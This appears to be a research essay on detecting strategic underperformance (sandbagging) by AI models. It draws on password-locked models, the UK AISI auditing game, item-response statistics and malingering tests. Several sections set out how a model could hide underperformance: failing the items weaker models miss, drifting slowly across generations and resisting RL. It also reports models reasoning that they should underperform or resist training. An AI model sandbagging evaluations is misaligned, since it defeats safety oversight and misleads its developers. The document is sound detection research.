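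Changing the answer format can lower a score by more than most real losses of ability do. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the prompt lists four lettered options, and the scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the options, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the answer texts. The model scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format.

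Training can also change how reliably a model follows a required format. The low-scoring Greek run left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. The scoring program then had to look for an answer elsewhere in the text, so a developer could not assume from the low score that the model had reasoned badly. In a separate experiment, RL cut the share of answers without the line from 24% to 2.5%.

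The data mixture is another possible cause. Half of the Greek training data contained no reasoning, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos included that half to preserve the models' ability to answer directly. Across 15 separately trained versions, they found that it accounted for most of the lost accuracy and much of the trouble with format. But when they left it out, the models could no longer switch properly between reasoning and answering directly.

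A developer with saved checkpoints can narrow down these causes by finding when the fall happened. They can test the middle checkpoint, then keep halving whichever part contains the fall, which locates it among 16 intervals in four tests. A fall that starts with a new batch of data suggests forgetting or a problem with the data mixture, while one that starts with safety training makes refusals a more likely cause. The search works only if the fall is much larger than the noise, and timing alone doesn't rule out sandbagging, since a model could learn to hold back at any of these stages.

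### The base model as a reference

The base model, which is the checkpoint from before post-training, seems like a more reliable reference than any later checkpoint. To underperform strategically, a model has to recognise a test, work out which score would serve its aim, and stick to that aim across questions. Evaluators often assume that a base model can't do this, because pretraining rewards only predicting text, and training that rewards results comes later.

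The assumption is plausible but weaker for recent models. Their pretraining text includes much writing about AI evaluations and sandbagging, and some developers add instructions and worked reasoning before pretraining ends. A base model can also underperform without trying to, because it continues whatever document it seems to be in. If a prompt resembles a weak student's homework, the model may answer as poorly as that student would.

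Elicitation is the larger problem. After 210 billion tokens of training, Madaan and colleagues' ten models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but 37.5% in the cloze format. The models had knowledge that the standard test missed, probably because they had not yet learned to connect an answer with its letter. When the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score in the standard format jumped at around 800 billion tokens. An evaluator who used only that format would have mistaken part of this jump for new knowledge.

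Poor elicitation of the base model makes the expected score for the finished model too low. So if the finished model scores below its base model, something has gone wrong, and poor elicitation of the base model can't explain it. A score above the base model's is much less informative, because the finished model could still be underperforming if the expected score was too low.

Trying several formats and keeping the best result reduces this error, as does showing the base model a few solved examples. During pretraining, an evaluator can also measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. For models of about a billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues found that this raised the ratio of real differences to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. This measure is less useful for comparing a base model with the finished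 one, because post-training changes how a model spreads probability over answers.

On long agent tasks, a base model may score close to zero however the evaluator prompts it, which leaves almost no room for a later score to be lower. Comparison with the base model would also miss a model that avoided learning a skill during RL, because that model's score would stay flat instead of falling. To detect this, a developer needs to know how much RL normally raises the score.

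Repeated RL runs can show how much results normally vary. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the average reward on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems as RL continued. Across three independent runs, the level at which the curve flattened varied by at most 0.015 either way, and the paper suggests an error margin of 0.02. A run with the same recipe that levelled off far lower would deserve investigation. The developer would have to compare it with other runs, because a model that had avoided successful attempts from the start would lower its own curve, and its later checkpoints would fit that curve well.

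### Who has the checkpoints

Developers have the checkpoints, training logs and data schedules of their own models, but not necessarily a record of comparable scores. Old results may come from a different harness, and retesting takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours to train their 20 repeated models and 94,000 for all the evaluations in their study.

Outsiders can study the question on open models. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints, none with more than 410 million parameters. The OLMo 2 checkpoints go up to 32 billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues had not released their 210 checkpoints when van der Wal and colleagues wrote. For closed frontier models, outside evaluators usually get the finished model or a version close to release, so they depend on the developer to test earlier checkpoints and report the scores.

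## Experiments with models made to underperform

When a released model scores lower than expected, an evaluator can rarely confirm why, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately making a model underperform. They can also measure the same model at full effort, so they know how far its score fell and can check whether an accurate expected score would have revealed the drop.

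In the simplest experiments, researchers prompt the model to underperform. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming. The model readily answered correctly under control instructions. According to Taylor and colleagues, this work showed that models could lower their scores specifically on dangerous-capability tests, and could also approximate less capable systems. A large drop on dangerous-capability tests alone would stand out against the model's other scores. But an evaluator would need a reference independent of the model's own scores to detect a model that matched a weaker system on every test.

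*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced models that underperform, without being told to, unless the prompt contains a password. One was a coding model with 7 billion parameters that imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing. An evaluator who knew the model's size would have expected much better code, so a scaling curve would probably have exposed the underperformance.

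### The auditing game

The UK AISI auditing game is a harder test because the "blue team" of testers didn't know which of the five models were sandbagging, or on which tests. A "red team" had prepared the models and chosen the five tests. For comparison, the blue team had one model it knew to be benign, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Cedar, the password-locked 70-billion-parameter Llama, held back on a wide range of tasks. Oak, the other sandbagging model, came from the same Llama but held back only on the Intercode CTF hacking challenges. The three benign models each had a feature meant to attract suspicion. Baobab, a version of Devstral-Small, overused double negatives. Maple, a version of Mistral-Large, sometimes switched languages. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which raised its parameter count to 73 billion.

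The rules kept sandbagging and benign models apart by requiring a ten-point gap for sandbagging models and a smaller one for benign models. On any test in the game, a benign model could score at most five points below the public model it came from.

In the first phase, the blue team couldn't train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It estimated the probability of sandbagging at 25% for Cedar and above 90% for every other model. It correctly judged that Oak was sandbagging, but it was most suspicious of Oak's answers to reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging.

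In the second phase, the blue team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It correctly raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging to 96% and lowered Maple's to 49%, but it also wrongly lowered Oak's to 49% and didn't change its mind about Baobab and Yew. It finished with two correct out of five. Taylor and colleagues think the percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because winning required at least 90% for each sandbagging model and at most 50% for each benign one.

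### Comparing each model with its original

The blue team couldn't compare the models with their originals, but Taylor and colleagues later published the originals' scores, which makes the comparison possible. The table gives each model's residual in percentage points, with its original's score as the expected score. Asterisks mark four results that the red team left out of the game.

| Test | Cedar (sandbagging) | Oak (sandbagging) | Baobab | Maple | Yew |
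|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | −14 | −8 | +10 | 0 | +2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | −4 | +5 | +6 | −2 | +1 |
| Intercode CTF (hacking) | −25 | −28 | −11* | −11* | −4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −12 | +1 | +13 | +3 | −4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | −41 | −63* | +10 | +1 | −29* |

If the blue team had known the original scores, it could have won the game by flagging every model that fell at least ten points short on any included test. This rule flags Cedar and Oak and clears the other three, but only because the red team had left out the results that would have caused false alarms. With the four omitted results included, it flags all five models.

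Such a comparison can mislead. Yew dipped 29 points at tic-tac-toe even though it performs exactly the same calculation as its original, because its extra layers made it slow and many games ran out of time. Oak's 63-point dip on the same test, the largest in the table, wasn't sandbagging either, since Oak scored only two points higher with its password. An evaluator of a real model would have to explain results like these instead of leaving them out.

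The passwords also show how much of each shortfall was hidden ability. The next table includes Beren and Tarun, two sandbagging models from an earlier trial game, both versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Model and test | Original | Without password | With password | Shortfall from original | Recovered by password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 89% | 75% | 90% | 14 | 15 |
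| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 56% | 31% | 58% | 25 | 27 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 56% | 28% | 41% | 28 | 13 |
| Beren, ARC-Challenge | 92% | 62% | 75% | 30 | 13 |
| Beren, MMLU | 82% | 58% | 62% | 24 | 4 |
| Tarun, BigCodeBench | 50% | 41% | 54% | 9 | 13 |

Comparison with the original model measures Cedar's sandbagging almost exactly but greatly overstates Beren's. Beren scored 24 points below its original on MMLU, but the password recovered only four of those points, so the training that made Beren underperform had probably damaged its knowledge too. The comparison understates Tarun's sandbagging, which lowered its programming score by 13 points. Tarun scored only nine points below its original, so the ten-point rule would have missed it.

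### Size and other scores as references

An outside evaluator might know a model's parameter count but not have the original model to compare it with. Judged by size, Yew and Cedar should both perform about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Yew, the benign model, scored 26 points below that Llama on the reasoning puzzles, 8 on programming, 38 on hacking and 23 on science. Cedar, the sandbagging model, scored 14, 4, 25 and 12 points below it on the same tests. A comparison based on size would therefore have made the benign model look worse than the sandbagging one on all four tests.

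The blue team mistakenly expected more from a large model than from its 8-billion-parameter reference, and put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Training compute would have been a better guide than parameter count, because nobody had trained the extra layers. But an outsider who estimated compute from the parameter count would have made the same error.

Cedar's pattern of scores wasn't much help either. On the same four tests, Cedar scored between 29% and 56% of the way from the small Llama to the large one, much as an ordinary model of intermediate size might. The red team had expected broad underperformance to look less suspicious when the blue team compared scores across tasks.

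Tic-tac-toe was the exception. Cedar scored 59%, far below both the small Llama (97%) and the large one (100%), yet the blue team gave only a 20% probability that it was sandbagging. They gave 90% for Maple, which scored 5%, and 80% for Baobab, which scored 28%, although both played about as well as or better than their original models, which scored 4% and 18%. Comparing Cedar with other Llama models would have exposed it, but scores varied so much between model families that 59% did not look low.

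A model that sandbags on only some tasks should be easier to catch by looking at its scores on the others. Oak did about as well as Maple on programming and science and somewhat worse on the puzzles, but it solved 28% of the hacking challenges, compared with Maple's 41%. The rules barred comparisons between the test models, and this one would have been inconclusive anyway, because with 78 challenges a 13-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, before allowing for ordinary differences between models.

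In the trial game, the blue team compared Tarun with the small Llama. Tarun scored about 30 points higher on hacking but about the same on programming, which suggested selective underperformance. The team put the probability that Tarun was sandbagging at 91%, though its strongest evidence came from the transcripts.

### Why imitation defeated the other checks

Tarun had learned from the answers of a model instructed to make plausible mistakes, and some of its errors were obviously deliberate. For example, one program stopped a loop a step early, and another returned a table without its last row. Cedar had learned from the ordinary output of a weaker model, so it made the same kinds of mistakes as a real weaker model, and reading more transcripts couldn't help much in detecting that it was underperforming.

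The blue team's reference model made this worse because it was the same benign model that Cedar imitated. Cedar's close resemblance to it therefore looked like ordinary weakness.

Changing the prompts didn't reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the benign ones either. The blue team expected sandbagging models to improve more than benign ones, but Cedar improved less than Yew and the small Llama. After the game, Taylor and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original models. The sandbagging models generally improved more than their originals, so an original can be a useful reference for the effect of prompting as well as for the score. Adding random noise to a model's weights, the detection method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), raised scores somewhat more on sandbagged tasks than on others, but too inconsistently to be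 reliable.

### Training as a source of a reference score

An evaluator who can train the model can use its score after training as the expected score. In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that improved most. Choosing the best version biases the expected score upwards, but this was still the most effective method the blue team tried.

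Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of a locked model's hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred. They suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice letter and is harder to memorise. One example can't teach a whole range of reasoning or hacking skills, but a locked model already has those skills, and the example seems to be enough to break its learned habit of answering like a weaker model.

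On the tests where the blue team tried training Cedar, the model scored higher after training than it did with its password. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one hacking demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, while the password recovered only 13. Either the password had not brought out all of Oak's abilities, or the training had added new ones.

Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, and the small Llama gained 10 on part of BIG-Bench Hard. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Baobab had been underperforming on GPQA, since it could score higher, but it wasn't concealing anything. The blue team kept its estimate for Baobab on GPQA at 90%. The original model's score would have been a useful second reference, because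 Baobab was already 13 points above it.

The demonstration may have to come from the suspect test itself. A science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on a reasoning puzzle improved only its puzzle score. The blue team didn't have time to train on the hacking test, which is probably why it missed Oak. UK AISI points out that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model, and that a perfect answer may be hard to demonstrate on open-ended tasks.

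Poor demonstrations produce a reference that is too low. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but didn't reach their own unlocked performance. Evaluators will face this problem with any model that is more capable than the people and models available to teach it.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's question) told it to. They then tried to restore its performance using weaker models as supervisors. Training on answers from GPT-4o-mini restored 85% to 94% of the model's normal performance, but training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model restored only 40%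 in mathematics. Reinforcement learning (RL) alone almost always failed, because the model learned to convince the weak supervisor with wrong answers. Training on the supervisor's answers first and then using RL restored 88% to 99%, even with the small Llama model.

Calculating those percentages requires knowing the model's normal performance. An evaluator of a real model would see only the score after training, and couldn't tell whether it was 40% or 99% of what the model could do. A scaling curve or a sibling model might help by providing an expected score. If the model still scored well below that after training, the evaluator would have a reason to keep looking.

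Training is less reliable when the model can tell that it is being trained. The Decoder reports that when Ryd and colleagues gave their model clues to whether it was in training or deployment, recovery with the small Llama fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In separate experiments, *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* found that training restored performance by weakening the model's general tendency to follow its system prompt, without making it averse to sandbagging. The same training might do little to restore performance in a model whose sandbagging didn't come from its prompt.

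### What locked models leave out

People made all of these locked models underperform. None of the models worked out that a low score would serve its aims, or chose which tests to fail and by how much.

Some experiments give the model a reason to underperform instead of training it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The experimenters still supplied both the goal and the threshold. *Propensities Please* uses a more explicit prompt, which says that the model needs to score low to remain deployed.

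Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging installed for an experiment. Taylor and colleagues note that a model without a ready-made policy for underperforming may have to reason about when and how to do it, and evaluators might be able to read that reasoning. But such a model might resist attempts to train the behaviour away, and its developers might adapt it to a known detector. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that worked well on one sandbagging model failed on versions retrained to evade it.

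Locked models also make comparison with a reference look easier than it would be in practice. Locking starts from an ordinary public model, so there is always an original that does not underperform. If a model began to sandbag during training, evaluators might have an earlier checkpoint, but Taylor and colleagues think such a checkpoint is unlikely to be both similarly capable and known to be benign.

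The auditing game can't provide error rates for any method either. The trial and final games used ten models in total, and all four sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. Only one blue team took part in each game.

### Blinded tests of reference-based detection

Nobody seems to have published a blinded test of a detector based on scaling curves. Evaluators in such a test would predict each model's score from its training compute, then use the residuals to identify underperforming models without knowing in advance which they were. Comparing the auditing game's models with their originals isn't an equivalent test, because it is already public which models were made to underperform, and the originals are much closer references than a curve.

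The nearest equivalent may be a test by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate the difficulty and slope of each question in eight safety benchmarks, much as Epoch AI does for whole benchmarks. An auditor can use these estimates to calculate how likely a model of a given overall level is to pass each question, then check whether its actual passes and failures fit those probabilities.

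Suppose a model should pass one question 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. Passing only the easy one has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, while passing only the hard one has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The total score is the same, but the second pattern is much more surprising. The person-fit statistic combines this information over the whole test:

person-fit = (log-probability of the observed answers − its expected value)/its standard deviation

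A very negative value means the answers are unusual for a model with that score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any run below the 10th percentile of ordinary models. The auditor didn't know which runs they had altered, and had no unaltered run of the same model for comparison. The test caught at least 80% of cases where a model changed its behaviour only on one category of question or only after a trigger phrase.

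At a 10% false-alarm rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8, which would raise a 1% prior probability of underperformance to about 7%. The method is also weak against a model that changes its behaviour on every question, because its results can then look like those of an ordinary model at a different level. For this case, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the model's estimated level with an earlier estimate, which must date from when the model was behaving normally.

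The experiment tested refusals rather than ability. The altered models were told to be as cautious as possible with harmful requests, and the benchmark counted a refusal as a pass. The same statistic could work on ability tests if a model failed easy questions while solving hard ones. Cedar would probably be a difficult case, because a truly weak model mostly fails the harder questions, and a good imitation of one would too.

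A blinded test of scaling curves would need both sandbagging and benign models. The benign ones would need to include some that ordinary fine-tuning had made worse, as it made Baobab and Maple worse on the hacking test.

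## What a model would need to stay on trend while underperforming

Unlike the locked models, a model that began to hold back for its own reasons would have to choose which tests to fail and by how much, then keep to those choices across thousands of separate answers. An evaluator can check for mistakes at each of these steps.

### Aiming at the right score

To avoid a dip, the model needs a fair estimate of both the score evaluators expect and the score it would get at full effort. Published trends provide the first for well-known benchmarks, but models are poor at estimating the second. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate on single-step tasks before trying them, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Suppose a model can solve 75% of a test but believes it can solve 85%. If it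 aims for 70% by deliberately failing about 18% of the questions it can solve, it will score about 62%.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Their predictions were just as accurate when the question was about capable AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The experiment tested behaviour rather than ability, but if models also lack special insight into their own ability, that would hinder them less in guessing what evaluators expect, because evaluators also base their expectations on other models.

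An evaluator can check for underperformance with a test whose expected score the model can't have read about. The evaluator can write new items, run them on a dozen reference models, and record the new model's predicted score before testing it.

The model also has to control how far its score falls. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to answer exam questions as a weak student would. Accuracy typically changed by less than a percentage point, and some models did slightly better. GPT-5 lost an average of 0.4 points over four exams. Models do lower their scores when researchers tell them to answer wrongly or train them to imitate a weaker model, so the result suggests that playing a weaker test-taker is harder than giving wrong answers. It is weak evidence about a model with a motive to underperform, because the prompts barely described the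 weak student and gave the models no reason to fail.

An evaluator can test whether a model is aiming at a fixed score by changing the difficulty of the task by a known amount. If a hint or a larger reasoning budget raises the scores of comparable models by 15 points and the new model's by two, the new model may be aiming at a fixed score. It may also be bad at using hints or extra reasoning, so the evaluator needs to know how much these gains normally vary between models.

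### Missing the right items

Two models can have the same total score but fail very different items. The next table compares two models on a test with four groups of 100 items. An ordinary model does its best and scores 60%. A stronger model could score 77%, but it deliberately misses a random 22% of the items it can solve, so it also scores 60%.

| Items | Ordinary model | Stronger model holding back at random |
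|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 88% | 74% |
| Fairly easy | 73% | 68% |
| Fairly hard | 50% | 57% |
| Hardest | 27% | 39% |
| Total | 60% | 60% |

The total score does not reveal the underperformance, but on the easiest items the stronger model scores 14 points too low, more than four standard errors. To avoid this pattern, the model would have to make its errors on the items that a weaker model would miss.

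To stay on trend while underperforming, a model would need to know which questions weaker models get wrong. Li and colleagues asked models to rate how hard each question would be for students, then compared the ratings with the models' own mistakes. On average, models rated a question they got wrong as harder than one they got right 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Difficulty for students is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. Of the medical licensing questions that students found hardest, 70% were easy for at least 90% of models. Evaluators should therefore measure difficulty by testing weaker models, not by asking experts which questions look hard.

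Greater ability doesn't seem to make this kind of imitation easier. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play school students of different levels on 631 mathematics questions, and compared the simulated success rates with those of real students. For eighth-grade questions, the correlation was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B, which could solve 83% of all the questions itself, and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, which could solve 93%. Lower ability didn't guarantee a better match either, since Llama-3-8B could solve 81% and had a correlation of only 0.44. These models were imitating children rather than weaker models. Training can also overcome the difficulty, as Cedar showed.

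Error patterns are much less useful for detecting underperformance when a model changes its behaviour on every question. The person-fit statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used caught 90% of runs in which the change affected one category of question, but only 35% of runs in which it affected all of them. Adding a 40-item comparison with the model's earlier level raised both figures to at least 94%. These were prompted models, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

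### What psychologists look for

Psychologists who test for faked impairments also rarely know how well the person could really do, which is why many of their tests look at the pattern of errors. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) lists the main strategies. The last column of the table adds a counterpart for AI models.

| Strategy | What gives a faker away | Counterpart for a model |
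|---|---|---|
| Floor effect | Failing very simple items that impaired patients pass | Include items that much weaker models solve |
| Below-chance score | Doing worse than guessing | Compare the score with chance on multiple-choice items |
| Performance curve | Success that doesn't fall as expected when items get harder | Group items by how often reference models solve them |
| Magnitude of error | Many errors of kinds that patients seldom make | Compare wrong answers with those of weaker models |
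| Learning principles | Recognising words no better than recalling them | Check that answer options and hints help as much as usual |
| Comparable items | Uneven results on similar items | Ask the same thing in several forms |

The Test of Memory Malingering uses the first two strategies. The examinee sees 50 line drawings, then picks each one out from a pair. The task looks harder than it is, and people with real impairments usually do well. Guessing would give about 25 right answers, but a score of 45 or less on the second trial is suspicious. The norms come from real patients, and for an AI model they would come from weaker models tested on the same items.

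Scoring below chance is strong evidence of faking, but many fakers don't score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* reports that in laboratory studies, below-chance scores identified 40% to 60% of people feigning memory loss and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 12.

This check also misses models that, like the small ones in *Below-Chance Blindness*, favour certain answer positions when told to sandbag. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the options to test whether a model's choices follow the position or the content. The paper warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both an honest model's accuracy and its spread of answers.

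The psychologists' tests have two weaknesses that probably carry over to tests of models. First, real impairment can look like faking. Walczyk and colleagues report that patients often do badly on the Rey Fifteen-Item Test, which asks them to reproduce 15 simple symbols from memory. Models also have odd gaps, so an easy item is only a fair check if comparable models reliably solve it. Second, people can be coached to evade the tests. Many people recognise the Test of Memory Malingering as a test for faking, and coached fakers are harder to catch with the Word Memory Test. Likewise, a language model may have read descriptions of every check in the table.

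### Agreement between runs and between tasks

Evaluators usually give a model each question in a separate run, so when it answers question 12, it has no record of what happened on question 11. The simulated agents in Dyer and colleagues' experiment could track their running total and stop short of the limit. A language model tested in separate runs has to reach a suitable total without being able to track it.

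Models are fairly good at agreeing without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models questions with several equally good answers and measured how often two runs chose the same one. Models often matched or beat people, and models from one family agreed more than mixed groups did. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option on a shuffled list. The tasks were neutral, so the results don't show how well runs would agree on which questions to fail.

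Repeated attempts test whether a model holds back on the same problems each time. Suppose a model can reliably solve 80% of the problems and none of the rest, and each run independently holds back on one solvable problem in eight. The model will score 70% on a single attempt, but in three attempts it will solve nearly all of the 80% at least once. Honest models also improve with extra attempts, so the evaluator should compare the gain with that of reference models that also score 70% on a single attempt. This check fails if the decision to hold back depends only on the question, because the decision is then the same in every run, though rewording the question may change it.

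The model also has to be consistent across related tasks. To detect faking, psychologists sometimes count low results across a whole set of tests. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* compared 57 adults with ADHD with 151 people told to fake it. Five or more results between the second and fourth percentiles were rare among the patients but identified about 58% of the fakers. Individual tests identified between none and 65% of them.

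Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests comparing a model's scores on similar tasks, especially when a misaligned model would particularly want to fail one of them. Like Anthropic's sketched safety cases, it suggests looking for scores that fall as models get larger. An evaluator can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as by presenting the same research task once as safety work and once as work on making models more capable.

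A model could avoid these discrepancies by holding back on every related task. But holding back on more tasks makes more of its ordinary work worse, which gives developers and users more chances to notice.

### Hiding the start

If the model began to hold back during training, its scores should fall at that checkpoint. The drop might not show if the shortfall grew by less than the noise between checkpoints, which on MATH-500 was large enough to hide a 10-point drop. It also might not show if the model began to hold back while its skill was still improving. For example, if a stage of training adds 12 points of ability and the model starts to hold back 10, the developer sees a gain of 2.

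Looking only for falls would miss the second case, so the developer should also compare each stage's gain with the gain that siblings or repeated runs got from that stage.

### When the trend itself has drifted

All these checks are harder to apply when the shortfall is spread over several generations. Suppose a developer's models have been improving by eight points a generation and the latest scores 50%. Over the next four generations, true scores keep rising at that rate, to 82%, but reported scores rise by only five points each time, to 70%.

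| Generation | True score | Reported score | Hidden deficit | Residual after refitting | Gain from training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 58% | 55% | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 66% | 60% | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 74% | 65% | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 82% | 70% | 12 | 0 | 16 |

When generation 1 came out, it was three points below the old trend, about half a standard error for the scaling curve in the earlier example. The developer would have had no reason to question the score, and would have added it to the data and refitted the curve. A line through the reported scores now fits them perfectly. With real noise, the residuals would be near zero instead of exactly zero, but the last model would still be underperforming by 12 points. Anthropic's argument from continuity for Claude Opus 4 would fail here, because each model looks like a modest improvement on the one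 before.

Keeping the old curve alongside the new one helps a little. Residuals from the old curve would be −3, −6, −9 and −12, and a shortfall that grows so steadily needs an explanation. But a real slowdown would produce the same numbers. To distinguish underperformance from a slowdown, the developer needs a reference that the reported scores haven't influenced.

Training directly lowers pretraining loss on every batch of text, so a model that held back would have to predict ordinary text badly while training pushed it to do better. If the loss kept improving on its old schedule, the slowdown in scores would need another explanation. But the formula that turns loss into an expected score has to be fitted to models from generation 0 and earlier. If the developer refits it to the reported scores, the expected scores will drift along with them. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what the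 model learned, or failed to learn, in post-training.

The developer can also compare each model's scores before and after training on the task. The last column of the table assumes that this training removes the whole deficit and also teaches each model new skill worth four points. The gain then grows from four points to 16 across the generations. Since every row includes the four points of new skill, the developer should look at how much the gain grows, not at its size in any one generation.

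This reference can fail if the model resists RL. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted RL on biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on related ones. Such models would score nearly as low after RL as before it, and only their performance on the related tasks would give the developer a reason for suspicion.

Results from unrelated developers can also expose a drift, unless their models fall behind at the same rate. Companies differ in their strengths, so a gap between two companies in one generation means little, but a gap that widened by three points every generation would be evidence of a drift. The companies are only partly independent, though, because they train on similar text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Li and colleagues found that models' ratings of difficulty agreed more with one another than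 with students' results. A clumsy prompt in a widely used harness could also hold back everyone's models together.

For a slow drift in scores to be sandbagging, each generation would have to hold back slightly more than the last, by about the amount needed to keep the drift gradual, with only published scores as a guide. An ageing evaluation harness or a gradual increase in refusals would produce the same drift without any coordination. An innocent cause is therefore more likely, but the developer would underestimate the model either way.

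### When training removes underperformance

Training rewards good performance, which is the main reason to doubt that a capable model could underperform for long. In *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, Joe Carlsmith proposes that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done so, existing training methods will nearly always get the model to do the task. He excludes wildly superhuman models.

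Redwood Research breaks the question down by the kind of training. If the developer has good demonstrations of the task, training on them should bring the model up to their level, or as close as it can get by imitation. After training on grandmasters' moves, a model that still plays chess worse than a grandmaster was probably worse to begin with, but one that now matches them might have been better than them all along. Training on demonstrations is also less reliable where models and people solve a problem differently, because a model might fail to copy a human hacker's steps and still be able to break into the system in its own way.

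For long reasoning or tasks beyond human ability, nobody can write good demonstrations, so the developer has to rely on RL. RL can only reinforce actions the model tries. If the model doesn't know which actions score well, or if good and bad actions are so similar that it sometimes takes a good one by accident, training will reinforce those good actions and the underperformance should fade. If the model knows exactly what to avoid, training may have nothing to reinforce. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that noticed an undisclosed flaw in Linux during pretraining and can take part in any number of hacking exercises without ever using it.

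So the score after RL should be a better reference for skills made up of many small steps than for tests that depend on one fact. Redwood Research is less worried about models that avoid learning a skill than about models that hide one, because a model can't easily avoid good actions without knowing what they are.

Redwood Research also considers whether a few slips could stop a model from underperforming altogether. Training on one good answer might make the model hold back less elsewhere, which would produce more good answers to train on. Training several different models on the best attempt by any of them would make underperforming harder to sustain, since they would all have to avoid the same actions and agree again on which to avoid after every mistake. There is little evidence for such a cascade. RL recovered the performance of password-locked models reasonably efficiently, but not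 as fast as would be expected from a cascade, and those models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging.

Jang and colleagues found that frontier models with enough information about their training sometimes reasoned explicitly about resisting it by limiting what they tried. They did so more often when they had picked up that information indirectly from their environment.

### What a model would gain

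A high score on a dangerous skill can lead to tighter safeguards or a cancelled release, so a misaligned model has a motive to score low there. But a developer may retrain or replace a model that looks weak, or give it less important work, so a model that wants influence also has a reason to score well. It would lose the most influence from broad shortfalls in useful skills such as programming, and the least from shortfalls in narrow, dangerous skills that ordinary users never ask for. Evaluators also have the fewest related tests for those narrow skills.

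A small shortfall is hard to detect, but it often won't change the developer's decision. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a dangerous skill. A model that could score 63% can get under the threshold by losing four points, which is less than one standard error on the scaling curve. A model that could score 82% has to lose 23 points, which is more than four standard errors. Evaluators therefore have most reason to doubt a low score, and most need a close reference, when the expected score is only slightly above the threshold.

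## How developers and outside evaluators use the comparison

Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, finished in October 2025, contains a detailed public argument, based on a trend, that the model was not sandbagging. The report deals with sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own and against its developer's wishes contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was partly reassured because Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, so it expected the model to fail visibly if it tried anything as complicated as sabotage. This reasoning would not hold if Opus 4 was making those errors on purpose, so Anthropic had to consider whether it was.

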